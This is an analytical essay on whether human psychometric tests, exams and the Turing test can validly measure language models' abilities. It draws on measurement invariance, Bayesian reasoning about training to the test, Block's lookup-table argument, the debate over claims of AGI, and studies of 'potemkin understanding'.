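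Scores on different benchmarks can correlate very strongly across models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Such a result supports inferences from one model to another, but it doesn't justify using human norms to interpret a model's scores.

Suppose, in the model of a score, that a single ability lay behind both the exam and the practical work, with positive loadings and the same intercepts as in people. Machines would then average above people on both measures or below them on both, depending on whether they had more or less of the ability. They could not average +2 on one and −1 on the other, so at least one intercept must differ from its value in people. We cannot tell which from these figures. The exam may be too easy for machines because of their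 memory, or they may have the legal ability but be held back in practice by something unrelated, such as having no access to the client's files.

All these figures are invented, and the error could go the other way. If machines averaged +2 on the exam and +3 in practice, human norms would lead us to underrate them. Only experiments can show which case is closer to the truth, such as tests of whether models can apply the concepts they can correctly define.

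Machines can do better than people at a hard memory task and worse at an easier one. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and compared the results with published data on people. When the task was to repeat nine digits in order, the models' accuracy was 75% and people's was 33%. When it was to repeat three digits backwards, the models' accuracy was 61% and people's was 96%. We would expect a person who is good at the nine-digit task to find three digits backwards trivial.

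The comparison has weaknesses. The digits stayed visible to the models, so the task did not really test their memory, and nobody gave the text versions to people. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of the models they did test were tiny. Some of the differences from people disappeared in larger models. In a version of the Stroop task, where the test-taker must name a colour and ignore a conflicting word, the conflict lowered the models' accuracy from 93% to 56% but people's only from 98% to 93%. Among the nine largest models, the difference from people was small and not statistically significant. But those nine still made many more false alarms than people when judging whether a letter matched the one two places earlier.

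### There is no average machine

Test publishers draw up separate norms for children of different ages. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, think this is impossible for machine IQ because there is no normative population of machines to supply the average. They ask what an IQ of 524 would mean for a machine. On the usual scale, that is about 28 standard deviations above the human average, and no person has a comparable score.

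Language models still present this difficulty. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a few originals. A developer could shift the group's average by releasing a thousand slight variants of one model, but nobody could shift the average for ten-year-olds this way. Researchers can still set norms for machines, but only for a carefully defined group, and those norms might go out of date within months.

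Besold and colleagues asked whether everything that passes an intelligence test must be intelligent, and whether everything intelligent must pass. They found reasons to doubt both. An intelligent being might fail because of how examiners give the test, which is why researchers test animals with rewards rather than instructions. A machine might pass because someone built it only to solve IQ problems. The choice of tasks in a test battery can also be a problem. In people, quick responses in simple choice tasks go with higher intelligence, but a computer's speed is no sign of its intelligence.

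Some of these points have lost force since 2015. Language models read instructions in ordinary English, so the format of a written test is now much less of an obstacle. Besold and colleagues also anticipated the dispute about moving the goalposts. The psychologist Douglas Detterman had proposed that experts in human intelligence assemble a battery of tests for machines. Besold and colleagues asked whether, once a machine passed it, the experts would be tempted to look for another battery that people could pass and the machine could not. Without an independent reason for choosing the tasks, nobody could tell whether the second battery was a better test or just a harder one for machines.

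### A personality test given to GPT-4

Sühr and colleagues draw the most radical conclusion, that researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI and develop tests specifically for it. They compare the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. In their view, a human test is tied to a particular population because its makers chose and scored the questions by fitting a statistical model to that population's answers. They call it an "ontological error" to treat a machine's score as a measure of the same trait without fitting the model again.

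The Big Five Inventory, a questionnaire about five broad personality traits, illustrates this problem. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive and "finds clever ways to do things", which should indicate open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. Researchers also gave the questionnaire to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times, using a setting that randomly varies its answers, and found a loading of 0.25. Squaring the loadings shows that open-mindedness accounts for 36% of the differences in people's answers to this item and about 6% of the differences in GPT-4's.

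This evidence is weaker than it looks. The human loading describes how answers differ between 470 people, but the loading for GPT-4 describes how one model's answers differ between a hundred attempts. If a researcher gave one person the questionnaire a hundred times, most of the variation would come from mood and carelessness, and the loadings would probably be low even if that person had a definite personality. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. They also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 always gave the same answer to each, although a stable trait might produce that kind of consistency. They report that other ways of varying the answers, such as telling the model to play different characters, did not lead to invariance either.

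*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier study by Dorner and colleagues, in which three language models tended to agree with both a questionnaire item and its opposite. People's answers fall into five groups that match the five traits, but the models' answers did not. The comparison therefore failed on structure, before loadings or intercepts could be compared.

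Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, avoided the problem of populations by treating each of 17 models as an individual. Models that scored high on a sexism questionnaire also tended to score high on a racism questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.47, much as in people. The researchers then had the models write reference letters for men and women, and recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users. The questionnaire scores did not have the expected link to this behaviour. Models with lower sexism scores tended to use more stereotyped language in their letters, and models with lower racism scores tended to differ more in what they recommended to Black and white users. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about women or Black people may trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not.

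### Are exams any different?

All this evidence concerns personality and attitudes, and it does not easily extend to tests of ability. On a questionnaire, respondents describe themselves, and a model can produce a flattering description without acting accordingly. On an exam, they have to perform the task being tested. A model cannot get 90% of a set of calculus problems right by agreeing with everything, and if it solves them, it can at least solve those problems. The case for abandoning human tests altogether is therefore much stronger for personality than for mathematics.

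Exams can still fail to be invariant, and researchers can check this question by question. Psychometricians say a question shows differential item functioning when its loading or intercept differs between two groups. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) check for this between people and chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (2024) gives a simple example of a possible cause. ChatGPT was poor at reading figures at the time, so adding a diagram could make a question harder for ChatGPT but not for a typical student.

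The evidence on exam questions is mixed. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to try out new questions on language models instead of students. The questions that people find hard are often hard for models too, but how closely the order of difficulty matches varies widely between tests. On 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam, ten models consistently made the questions look easier than they were for people. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared 18 models with human test-takers in three subjects and found none reliable enough to replace people in such trials. Some of what makes a question difficult seems to be the same for people and models, which can't be said of the personality test, but the overlap seems too small for a score to mean the same thing for both.

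In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis observes that examiners leave out whatever all human candidates can do. A school science test may ask what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but not whether one can fold a watermelon. Exams also do not reward a candidate for answering "I don't know", although a doctor or lawyer who cannot recognise the limits of their own knowledge is dangerous. Davis was writing about systems of the GPT-3 generation, and the watermelon question is no longer much of an obstacle for machines, but his point about exams still holds. Exams test only abilities in which people differ, so a machine may lack an ability that all people share without losing marks.

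### One success or one odd failure

If a single success is poor evidence about a machine's other abilities, a single failure should be too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue for both claims. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are very many goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary, so for any formula that puts a system at one level of general intelligence, an equally plausible formula puts it at another. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", as uneven as Schneider's savants and sometimes uneven even within a single field.

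Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example of an odd failure comes from image recognition. Engineers can alter a photograph so slightly that people don't notice, but a program that labelled the original correctly now gives an absurd label. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the program never understood what it was labelling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that these programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people cannot see. On this account, the program makes unfamiliar errors because it uses an unfamiliar method. People also make visual errors when they see optical illusions, and these errors aren't taken as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

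The comparison with optical illusions is fair, but we excuse people's illusions because we have abundant independent evidence of what else people can do, and we may not have that for a machine. If we know a system only from its exam results, an absurd mistake is one of the few other pieces of evidence, and it should count for something. The rule also covers only a single task or a small range of tasks. If a machine repeatedly fails at what an exam is supposed to indicate, such as applying the principles it has just stated, a critic has more than one odd failure to argue from.

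The other half of the rule is too strict if taken literally. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that excellent performance on one type of task cannot justify assumptions about a system's abilities beyond it. That is right when all the evidence about how the abilities are related comes from people. But if researchers had measured the relationship among machines, they could infer a good deal from one result. In the law exam example, someone who knew the machines' averages and the 0.9 correlation between their exam scores and their ability in practice could predict that a machine scoring +4 on the exam would be at about +0.8 in practice, and could be more confident of this than of any prediction about a person.

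### Does a score need an ability behind it?

Someone might object that hidden abilities don't matter. A model that answers 90% of the questions on a bar exam has done so whether or not it has any legal ability. Besold and colleagues accept a version of this view, allowing that researchers can compare programs on IQ problems without calling any of them intelligent. Sühr and colleagues also concede much of it. They discuss the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who defends benchmarks as a way to rank models and so drive research forward, and they agree that benchmarks serve this purpose well.

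The objection is correct but limited. A score shows that the machine did something, and if the tested task is useful, as translation is, the machine is useful for it. People who dismiss a translation because the machine "doesn't really understand" have not shown that anything is wrong with the translation.

However, inferring anything else from a score has the same problem even if we don't assume hidden abilities. The 1% in the law exam example came from two observable scores, their averages and their correlation, so it would be the same if legal ability did not exist. A score on one set of questions may not even predict the score on another set of the same kind. Sühr and colleagues cite researchers who rebuilt two well-known image recognition tests from scratch. The programs' ranking stayed much the same, but their accuracy changed. Sühr and colleagues add that rankings are stable only among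 models trained on the same data, which is never true of a model and a person.

Someone who objects that a score is only a fact about performance cannot also claim that the machine is as intelligent as a person with the same score, because that is a claim about what produces the performance. They can still use the score to predict how well the machine will do on other tasks, as employers do with applicants, but only from correlations and averages that someone has measured on machines. Where nobody has measured them, it is often simpler to test the machine on the task that matters. A law firm that wants to know whether a machine can handle clients' cases can give it some old cases and have its lawyers judge the work.

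## Does it matter how a machine came to pass the test?

A law firm that wants a machine for one kind of work can test it on old cases of that kind. General intelligence covers far more kinds of work than anyone could test, so an examiner has to pick a few tasks and use them to judge the rest. This works only if candidates who lack general intelligence have no easy way to pass.

### A quick test for a great city

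The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained such tests with an example about cities in *Can Machines Think?* (2004; first published in 1985). Suppose we call a city great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch a professional sports match and eat French pike dumplings for lunch. The dumplings don't make the city great, but a place that offers all four things on an ordinary day will almost certainly offer a great deal else, so a visitor can check those four and skip the rest.

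A small town could pass the test for a great city without being one. Dennett imagined Great Falls, Montana, hiring some basketball players, a few dozen musicians and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. He didn't think this spoiled the test, because he could see no reason why a town would bother to cheat.

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge may ask about anything, so a machine that did well would presumably be capable of much that the judge never asked about. In *Turing Tests*, Firschein (1986) quotes Dennett's view that Turing meant the test as a "philosophical conversation-stopper", hard enough to satisfy any sceptic. Dennett also complained that weakened versions of it were everywhere.

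He thought it unlikely that any computer would ever pass. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that in March 2025 researchers in San Diego found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. How much this proves depends on how hard the judges probe. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows Dennett's later distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Chatting with a machine and noticing nothing odd is a much weaker test than having an expert look for its weak points.

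Developers of AI, unlike the citizens of Great Falls, have strong reasons to design their systems to do well on the test. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, gives an example of how this can affect a test. A school inspector wants to judge the all-round education of some 14-year-olds. She asks them about the French Revolution and prime numbers and has them play some Mozart, and they do very well. Then she learns that the head teacher knew what she would ask, and that for three years the school has taught only eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart's operas. From the same answers, she can still conclude that the pupils know those subjects, but she can no longer conclude much about their education as a whole.

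Armstrong also describes the opposite case. If engineers built a program to track rats through a city, gave it the Turing test on a whim and found that it passed, the result would be very strong evidence of intelligence, because nobody had prepared the program for conversation.

### How much a pass is worth

We can put numbers on the inspector's change of mind. Take 1,000 machines, of which 100 have general ability and 900 lack it, so that before any test the chance that a given machine is able is 10%. Suppose that 90% of the able machines pass a certain exam. What a pass is worth then depends on how many of the others pass too. By Bayes' theorem,

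P(able | pass) = P(able) × P(pass | able) / [P(able) × P(pass | able) + P(unable) × P(pass | unable)]

The expression P(able | pass) means the probability that a machine is able, given that it passed.

| | Exam that is hard to pass without the ability | Same exam, machines built to pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Able machines that pass | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Unable machines that pass | 9 of 900 (1%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
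| Chance that a machine that passes is able | 90/99 = 91% | 90/630 = 14% |

The exam and the able machines' performance are the same in both columns. If only 1% of unable machines pass, a pass raises the chance that a machine has the ability from 10% to 91%. If developers have found ways to get 60% of unable machines to pass, a pass raises that chance only to 14%.

A pass by a machine built for the exam still raises the chance that it is able from 10% to 14%. That is weak evidence of ability, and it is a mistake to treat it as evidence against ability. A failure can remain quite informative even when everyone is aiming at the exam, long after a pass has stopped identifying good machines. Of the 370 machines that fail in the second column, only 10 are able, or under 3%.

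The obvious remedy is a second test that the developers didn't foresee. If 90% of able machines and 1% of unable ones also pass this test, a machine that has passed both has a 94% chance of being able. This assumes that whatever got the unable machines through the first test doesn't help them pass the second. If the second test is another exam of the same kind, most of the 540 unable machines will pass again, and the chance will stay near 14%. Many passes on similar exams are therefore much weaker evidence of ability than their number suggests.

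The discussion so far leaves out the possibility that preparing for an exam makes a machine more able. Studying for exams sometimes educates people, and this omission will matter when we discuss language models.

### An IQ program and a chess champion

In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe, of Monash University in Australia, described a program of under a thousand lines that took IQ tests. It recognised common types of question, such as number series, and applied a ready-made rule to each. It scored close to the human average on several published tests, though it did badly on a few others. Anyone who read the code could see that it did nothing else, so nobody credited it with average human intelligence. A score of 100 on a varied test is good evidence of ordinary mental ability in a person, but Sanghi and Dowe showed that a short program with essentially no general ability could get one too.

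Chess is a more interesting case because researchers had said in advance what they expected. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

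When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it examined about 200 million positions a second but could not hold a conversation. Newell, Shaw, Simon and Hofstadter had treated chess as Dennett treated the orchestra and the Rembrandt, assuming that anything able to play well must have many other abilities too. In the terms of the calculation, they put the chance that a narrow machine would beat the world champion close to zero. That was a fair guess when every strong player was a person, but Deep Blue refuted it. The result also made chess weaker evidence about later machines, because everyone now knew that fast search was enough to win.

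In both cases, observers could see without a theory of intelligence that the machine was confined to its task, and they learned more from this than from the score. Observers can't check this as easily for a system that also writes essays, translates and repairs software.

### A table with every answer in it

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of a machine passing the test in the wrong way. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, sets out Block's argument in detail. The machine stores every possible typed conversation of up to an hour with a judge in which the machine's side sounds like an ordinary person. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next line. At each later turn, it finds a conversation that matches everything typed so far.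 In a tidier version, programmers prepare one reply to each thing the judge could type at each point, perhaps modelled on what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say. McDermott adds that the table must also store pauses, because Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

Block's machine only looks up its replies, yet it would pass any test of an hour or less, provided that the judges could not compare notes and discover that they had all talked to the same simulated character. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence in its replies belonged to its programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

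If Block is right about the table, passing the test cannot logically guarantee intelligence, but it could still be excellent evidence of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* draws this distinction. It also reports McDermott's estimate that a table for a conversation of 50 exchanges would need about 10²²²⁷⁸ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

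Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts Block's point in principle but calculates that it matters little in practice. A conversation that carries n bits of information is one of about 2ⁿ possibilities, so a lookup table that covers them all needs about 2ⁿ entries. Shieber takes an estimate from physics that the universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits and rounds it up to 10²⁰⁰, or roughly 2⁶⁷⁰. Since English carries about one bit per character, a table as large as the universe could cover only conversations of up to about 670 characters, or 140 words, which people speak in under a minute.

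A machine might also pass by luck, so Shieber considers how quickly repeated tests reduce that chance. If a machine can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it does so in more than three quarters of 1,000 randomly drawn conversations is about 1 in 10²⁷.

The weak point is the assumption that questions are drawn at random. Armstrong's inspector did not draw hers at random from everything a child might learn, and the head teacher exploited this. Exam boards don't draw theirs at random either. The encyclopedia also points out that ruling out a complete table does not rule out every other shortcut. Deep Blue, for example, did not store every possible chess game, and it was small enough to fit in a room. Shieber has shown that a long, unpredictable conversation defeats pure memorisation, but this result has little bearing on a machine that memorises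 some things and works out others by narrow rules.

McDermott disputes the principle itself. He thinks people find the table stupid because they look at the little program that searches it, when they should consider the table as a whole. Suppose scientists one day write a program that models a human mind, and we are willing to call it intelligent. Programmers often make a program faster by computing results in advance and storing them. An automatic procedure could in principle keep doing this until only stored replies remained, one for every possible conversation. The result would be Block's table, produced without anyone writing Aunt Bertha's answers by hand. McDermott argues that we should credit this optimised version with whatever mental states we credited to the original. He claims only that nobody can dismiss out of hand the idea that the table is intelligent.

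One objection to McDermott's answer is that the thinking took place while the procedure was filling the table, and none takes place when the machine merely fetches a reply. His answer also makes the table's origin oddly important. If Aunt Bertha had supplied the replies herself, the intelligence would plainly be hers, so two tables with identical contents could deserve different verdicts. On either view, the replies alone are not enough to determine whether the machine is intelligent.

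### Should machines and people meet the same standard?

The main objection to everything above is based on the fact that we call colleagues intelligent without looking inside their heads. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current LLMs are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

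As Johnson reports, they look for breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance in each. They don't require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike way of working, because no person is perfect or has mastered everything, and the human brain is only one possible design. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next is gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. In February 2026 they judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers.

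Chen and colleagues argue that machines should be held to the same standard of proof as people. In the central passage, reprinted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that with other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". They say we judge people by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and although no single test is decisive, the evidence accumulates. They suspect that sceptics, who in their view keep retreating to new demands, are biased in favour of human beings. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for LLMs.

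*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, a longer paper by Shieber, gives two examples that help explain the appeal of this view. In the first, you have talked with Pietro for an hour in perfect Italian, and a friend tells you that he isn't really fluent and is only faking it to win a scholarship. The remark is silly, because speaking like that is what being fluent means. In the second, someone says that Peter, who has top marks at school and two perfect SAT scores, isn't really intelligent. People who approve of Turing's test find this remark just as silly.

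The two remarks rely on different kinds of evidence. An hour of Italian is a large sample of fluency itself, so it makes no sense to say that someone faked fluency for that long. Peter's SAT scores only indicate general intelligence, and a candidate could conceivably get those scores without the other abilities that general intelligence involves.

We also judge people by more than their behaviour. When a stranger asks us the way, we assume they have general intelligence before they finish the sentence, because nearly all adults have it. In the calculation, the starting probability for a person is close to 100%, so weak evidence is enough. Chen and colleagues are right that we ask less of people, but this is justified because we already know so much about people in general.

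In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that when we see clever output, part of our evidence of intelligence is that a human being produced it without help from a phone. He compares this with judging whether something in a grocery store grew on a plant. A quick look is normally enough, but it would not be if we learned that many people had worked hard to make convincing imitation fruit and that the store might stock it. Being more careful then would not be a prejudice against fruit. An LLM did not grow up or go to school, and large teams of engineers built it to produce good answers. Maudlin would find the inference to intelligence much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved.

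How a machine came to pass a test seems to matter, and treating people and machines equally supports this view. An examiner who learns that a person saw the exam paper in advance also discounts the result. Applying the same rule to people and machines can therefore lead to different conclusions from the same marks if they got those marks in different ways.

Another reader asked Maudlin whether any performance could be good enough on its own. He said no, and gave the look-up table as proof. That goes well beyond his argument about fruit. If knowing a machine's origin makes a pass less surprising, each pass is weaker evidence that the machine is able. But a pass would be no evidence at all only if unable machines did exactly as well as able ones on every test anyone could devise. Suppose that able machines pass each new kind of test nine times in ten and unable ones once in ten, and that the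 tests are independent. Three passes then multiply the odds that a machine is able by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. For the machine with a 14% chance of being able, that would raise the chance to above 99%. Maudlin also cites LLMs as proof that an unintelligent system with generally good output can be much smaller than the universe, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and LLMs as the same kind of black box. We do not know how the brain produces intelligent behaviour, and we have no alternative explanation of that behaviour that leaves out intelligence. Engineers built LLMs, however, and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction (a token is a word or part of one). Vannacci thinks that this principle explains LLMs' behaviour without any appeal to understanding, and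 that establishing general intelligence would require behaviour the principle could not fully explain.

No machine could meet that demand, however intelligent it was, because everything a machine does can be fully explained by its mechanism. The same is presumably true of brains, and if neuroscientists explained the brain completely, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. "It predicts the next token" also describes only what developers trained the network to do, not how the network does it. A network might predict the last line of a proof from stored text, or by doing something like following the proof. Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist who co-wrote the *Nature* commentary, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

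A better version of Vannacci's objection applies when we know of a specific shortcut. If a model has stored the answers to an exam, they fully explain its marks, and we don't need legal or medical ability to explain them. That claim is about one model and one exam, and researchers can check it by changing the questions.

Chen and colleagues also respond to critics' common objection that a child learns a concept from a few examples while a model needs enormous amounts of text. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one. Elisa Freschi, another commenter at Daily Nous, answers that the gap between a child and an LLM is so large that the two must be doing different things, with the child recognising a pattern and the model relying on sheer quantity.

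The chess comparison is sound for people who already agree that both players are masters. But the amount of practice can affect whether a performance is evidence of the ability being tested. If someone solves a new type of puzzle after seeing two examples, they have probably understood it. If they needed a million, they may instead have seen nearly every variant, so we would want to test them on a new one.

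### Broad training and training for the test

Maudlin's point about origin applies only partly to today's LLMs, because their training resembles both of Armstrong's cases. The first stage uses a large share of the text people have put on the internet. Developers did not design this stage to prepare models for the bar exam or medical licensing exams, so good marks on those exams were at first a little like the rat-tracker's surprising pass. However, the text includes textbooks, past papers and worked solutions. One commenter in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) notes that if a question and its answer were in a model's training data, the model has quite likely memorised them.

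Later stages of training aim much more directly at correct answers. Another commenter there describes how developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verified rewards. The model writes out its reasoning on a great many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers. This is coaching on a scale no school could match, and it favours subjects with checkable answers. The same commenter thinks it has taught models real problem-solving, since they solve olympiad problems they have not seen before.

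The breadth of the preparation matters. If the school in Armstrong's example had prepared its pupils for every subject that any inspector might raise, they would be well educated. Training can therefore raise the number of able machines as well as the number of unable ones that pass. Suppose broad training has made 500 of the 1,000 machines able, and 60% of the rest still pass the exam. Then 450 able machines and 300 unable ones pass, so a machine that passes has a 60% chance of being able. The chance was 14% for machines built only for the exam and 91% for an exam that nobody had prepared for. These figures are invented, but most arguments about LLM exam results are in effect about which of these two columns of the table the models belong in, and the models probably don't belong in either.

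The discount should also vary by task. It should be largest for standard exams with published past papers and a marking key, and smallest for tasks that nobody could have prepared the model for. Nautilus (2026) reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 60 years. The model supplied the main logical step, and leading mathematicians verified it. This is strong evidence of mathematical ability, because the model could not have learned the solution before it existed. It is weaker evidence of general ability, because training on checkable problems favours subjects like mathematics. The same article mentions a new test on which some newer models did worse than older ones, which suggests that improvement in one area need not bring improvement everywhere.

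A machine's training can also suggest where its marks will mislead. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher who runs Leiter Reports, says law professors have found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to training on judges' written opinions, which give the facts and the legal doctrine but in some cases leave out part of the real reasons, such as views about social policy or politics. A commenter replies that developers could train a model on further principles or in simulated disputes until it ruled more like a judge. Perhaps they could, and lawyers could check by comparing the model's rulings on recent cases with the judges' own. Leiter's argument is more useful than a general verdict on machines because he identifies a particular failure that high marks in law would hide, and where to look for it.

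## Do machines that pass exams have the abilities the exams stand for?

An exam board asks a few dozen questions and assumes that a candidate who answers them well can handle the rest of the subject. Researchers can study whether this assumption holds for machines, a question of predictive validity, by giving a model an exam question and then a task the question is supposed to stand for.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

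*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) explains why short exams work for people. There are countless ways to misunderstand a concept, but people misunderstand it in only a few, and they do so consistently. A haiku, for example, has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question can expose the mistake.

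To state this exactly, let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation f assigns 1 to each text it counts as valid and 0 to each text it doesn't. Let f* be the correct interpretation, and let Fₕ be the set of interpretations, right and wrong, that people might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts such that

if f ∈ Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

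In other words, any person who gets everything in S right understands the concept. Suppose people hold only three views of the haiku: the correct one, the 5-8-5 view, and the view that any three-line poem will do. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone set, because only people with the correct view will say it isn't a haiku. But a machine might classify poems in a way that no person does, for example by never counting poems about the sea as haikus. If the test poem is about the sea, the machine will give the right answer without understanding what a haiku is.

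Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages. A model has it when its interpretation of a concept matches the correct one, f*, on a keystone set but differs from f* elsewhere. They conclude that exams designed for people are valid for LLMs only if LLMs misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem by rhyming "out" with "soft". When asked separately whether those two words rhyme, it said no.

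### What the models could define but not use

The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each concept and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly in three tasks. In the classification task, it judged whether an example was an instance of the concept. In the generation task, it wrote an instance that met set conditions, such as a haiku about friendship containing the word "shield". In the editing task, it changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

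Another test checked whether each model's answers were consistent. The researchers had the model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example.

The second main procedure needs no human graders. The researchers gave a model a question from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. If the model answered correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and then graded its answers in a fresh query. It also wrote and graded slightly wrong answers, so that a model could not do well by approving everything. Any grade that differed from the expected one counted as a failure. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, answered correctly that they were third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call the resulting failure rate a lower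 bound because the procedure misses cases in which a model approves its own mistakes.

The published error rates for yes-or-no judgements are doubled, so that guessing would score 1. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, it gets (1 − k)/2 of all the questions wrong on average, and doubling this gives 1 − k, the share it doesn't know. But a reader who sees 0.55 for classification may think that models got 55% of the answers wrong, when the figure was about 28%. The published rates for generation and editing are not doubled. The table gives ordinary error rates throughout.

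| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing | Disagreed about its own example | Failed the automatic procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% | 41% |
| Claude-3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% | 25% |
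| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% | 41% |
| o1-mini | – | – | – | 8% | 33% |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 2% | 33% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% | 11% | 31% |

The reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and o3-mini) contradicted themselves about their own examples much less often than GPT-4o did, but did no better on the automatic procedure.

### Would people do better?

Critics reply that people memorise definitions too. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, but still fail to find one in a table of payoffs. If so, a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people, and machines are not alone in failing to use concepts they can define. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, so the human error rates are unknown.

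The models made some mistakes that few people who understood the concept would make. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, and then proposed a triangle with sides of 7, 2 and 4. Other tasks were hard in themselves. One asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with a specified number of outcomes in which no player could gain without another losing, sometimes with no number used twice. Gemini-2.0 failed every generation task in game theory, but many economics students might fail some of them too.

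Some of the models' errors on psychological biases may be disagreements with the psychologists who set the correct answers. The examples to classify were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Whether a post shows "normalcy bias" is partly a matter of opinion. The models' error rates in this domain were 31 to 41%, compared with 9 to 27% in game theory, where an answer is right or wrong.

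Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that asking for one definition is too small a test. They also required up to four correct classifications, then checked whether the model could answer ten more questions about the concept. The extra requirement helped only modestly. That is evidence against the objection, but the check was severe if it required ten correct answers out of ten, because a student who is right 90% of the time gets ten in a row only 35% of the time.

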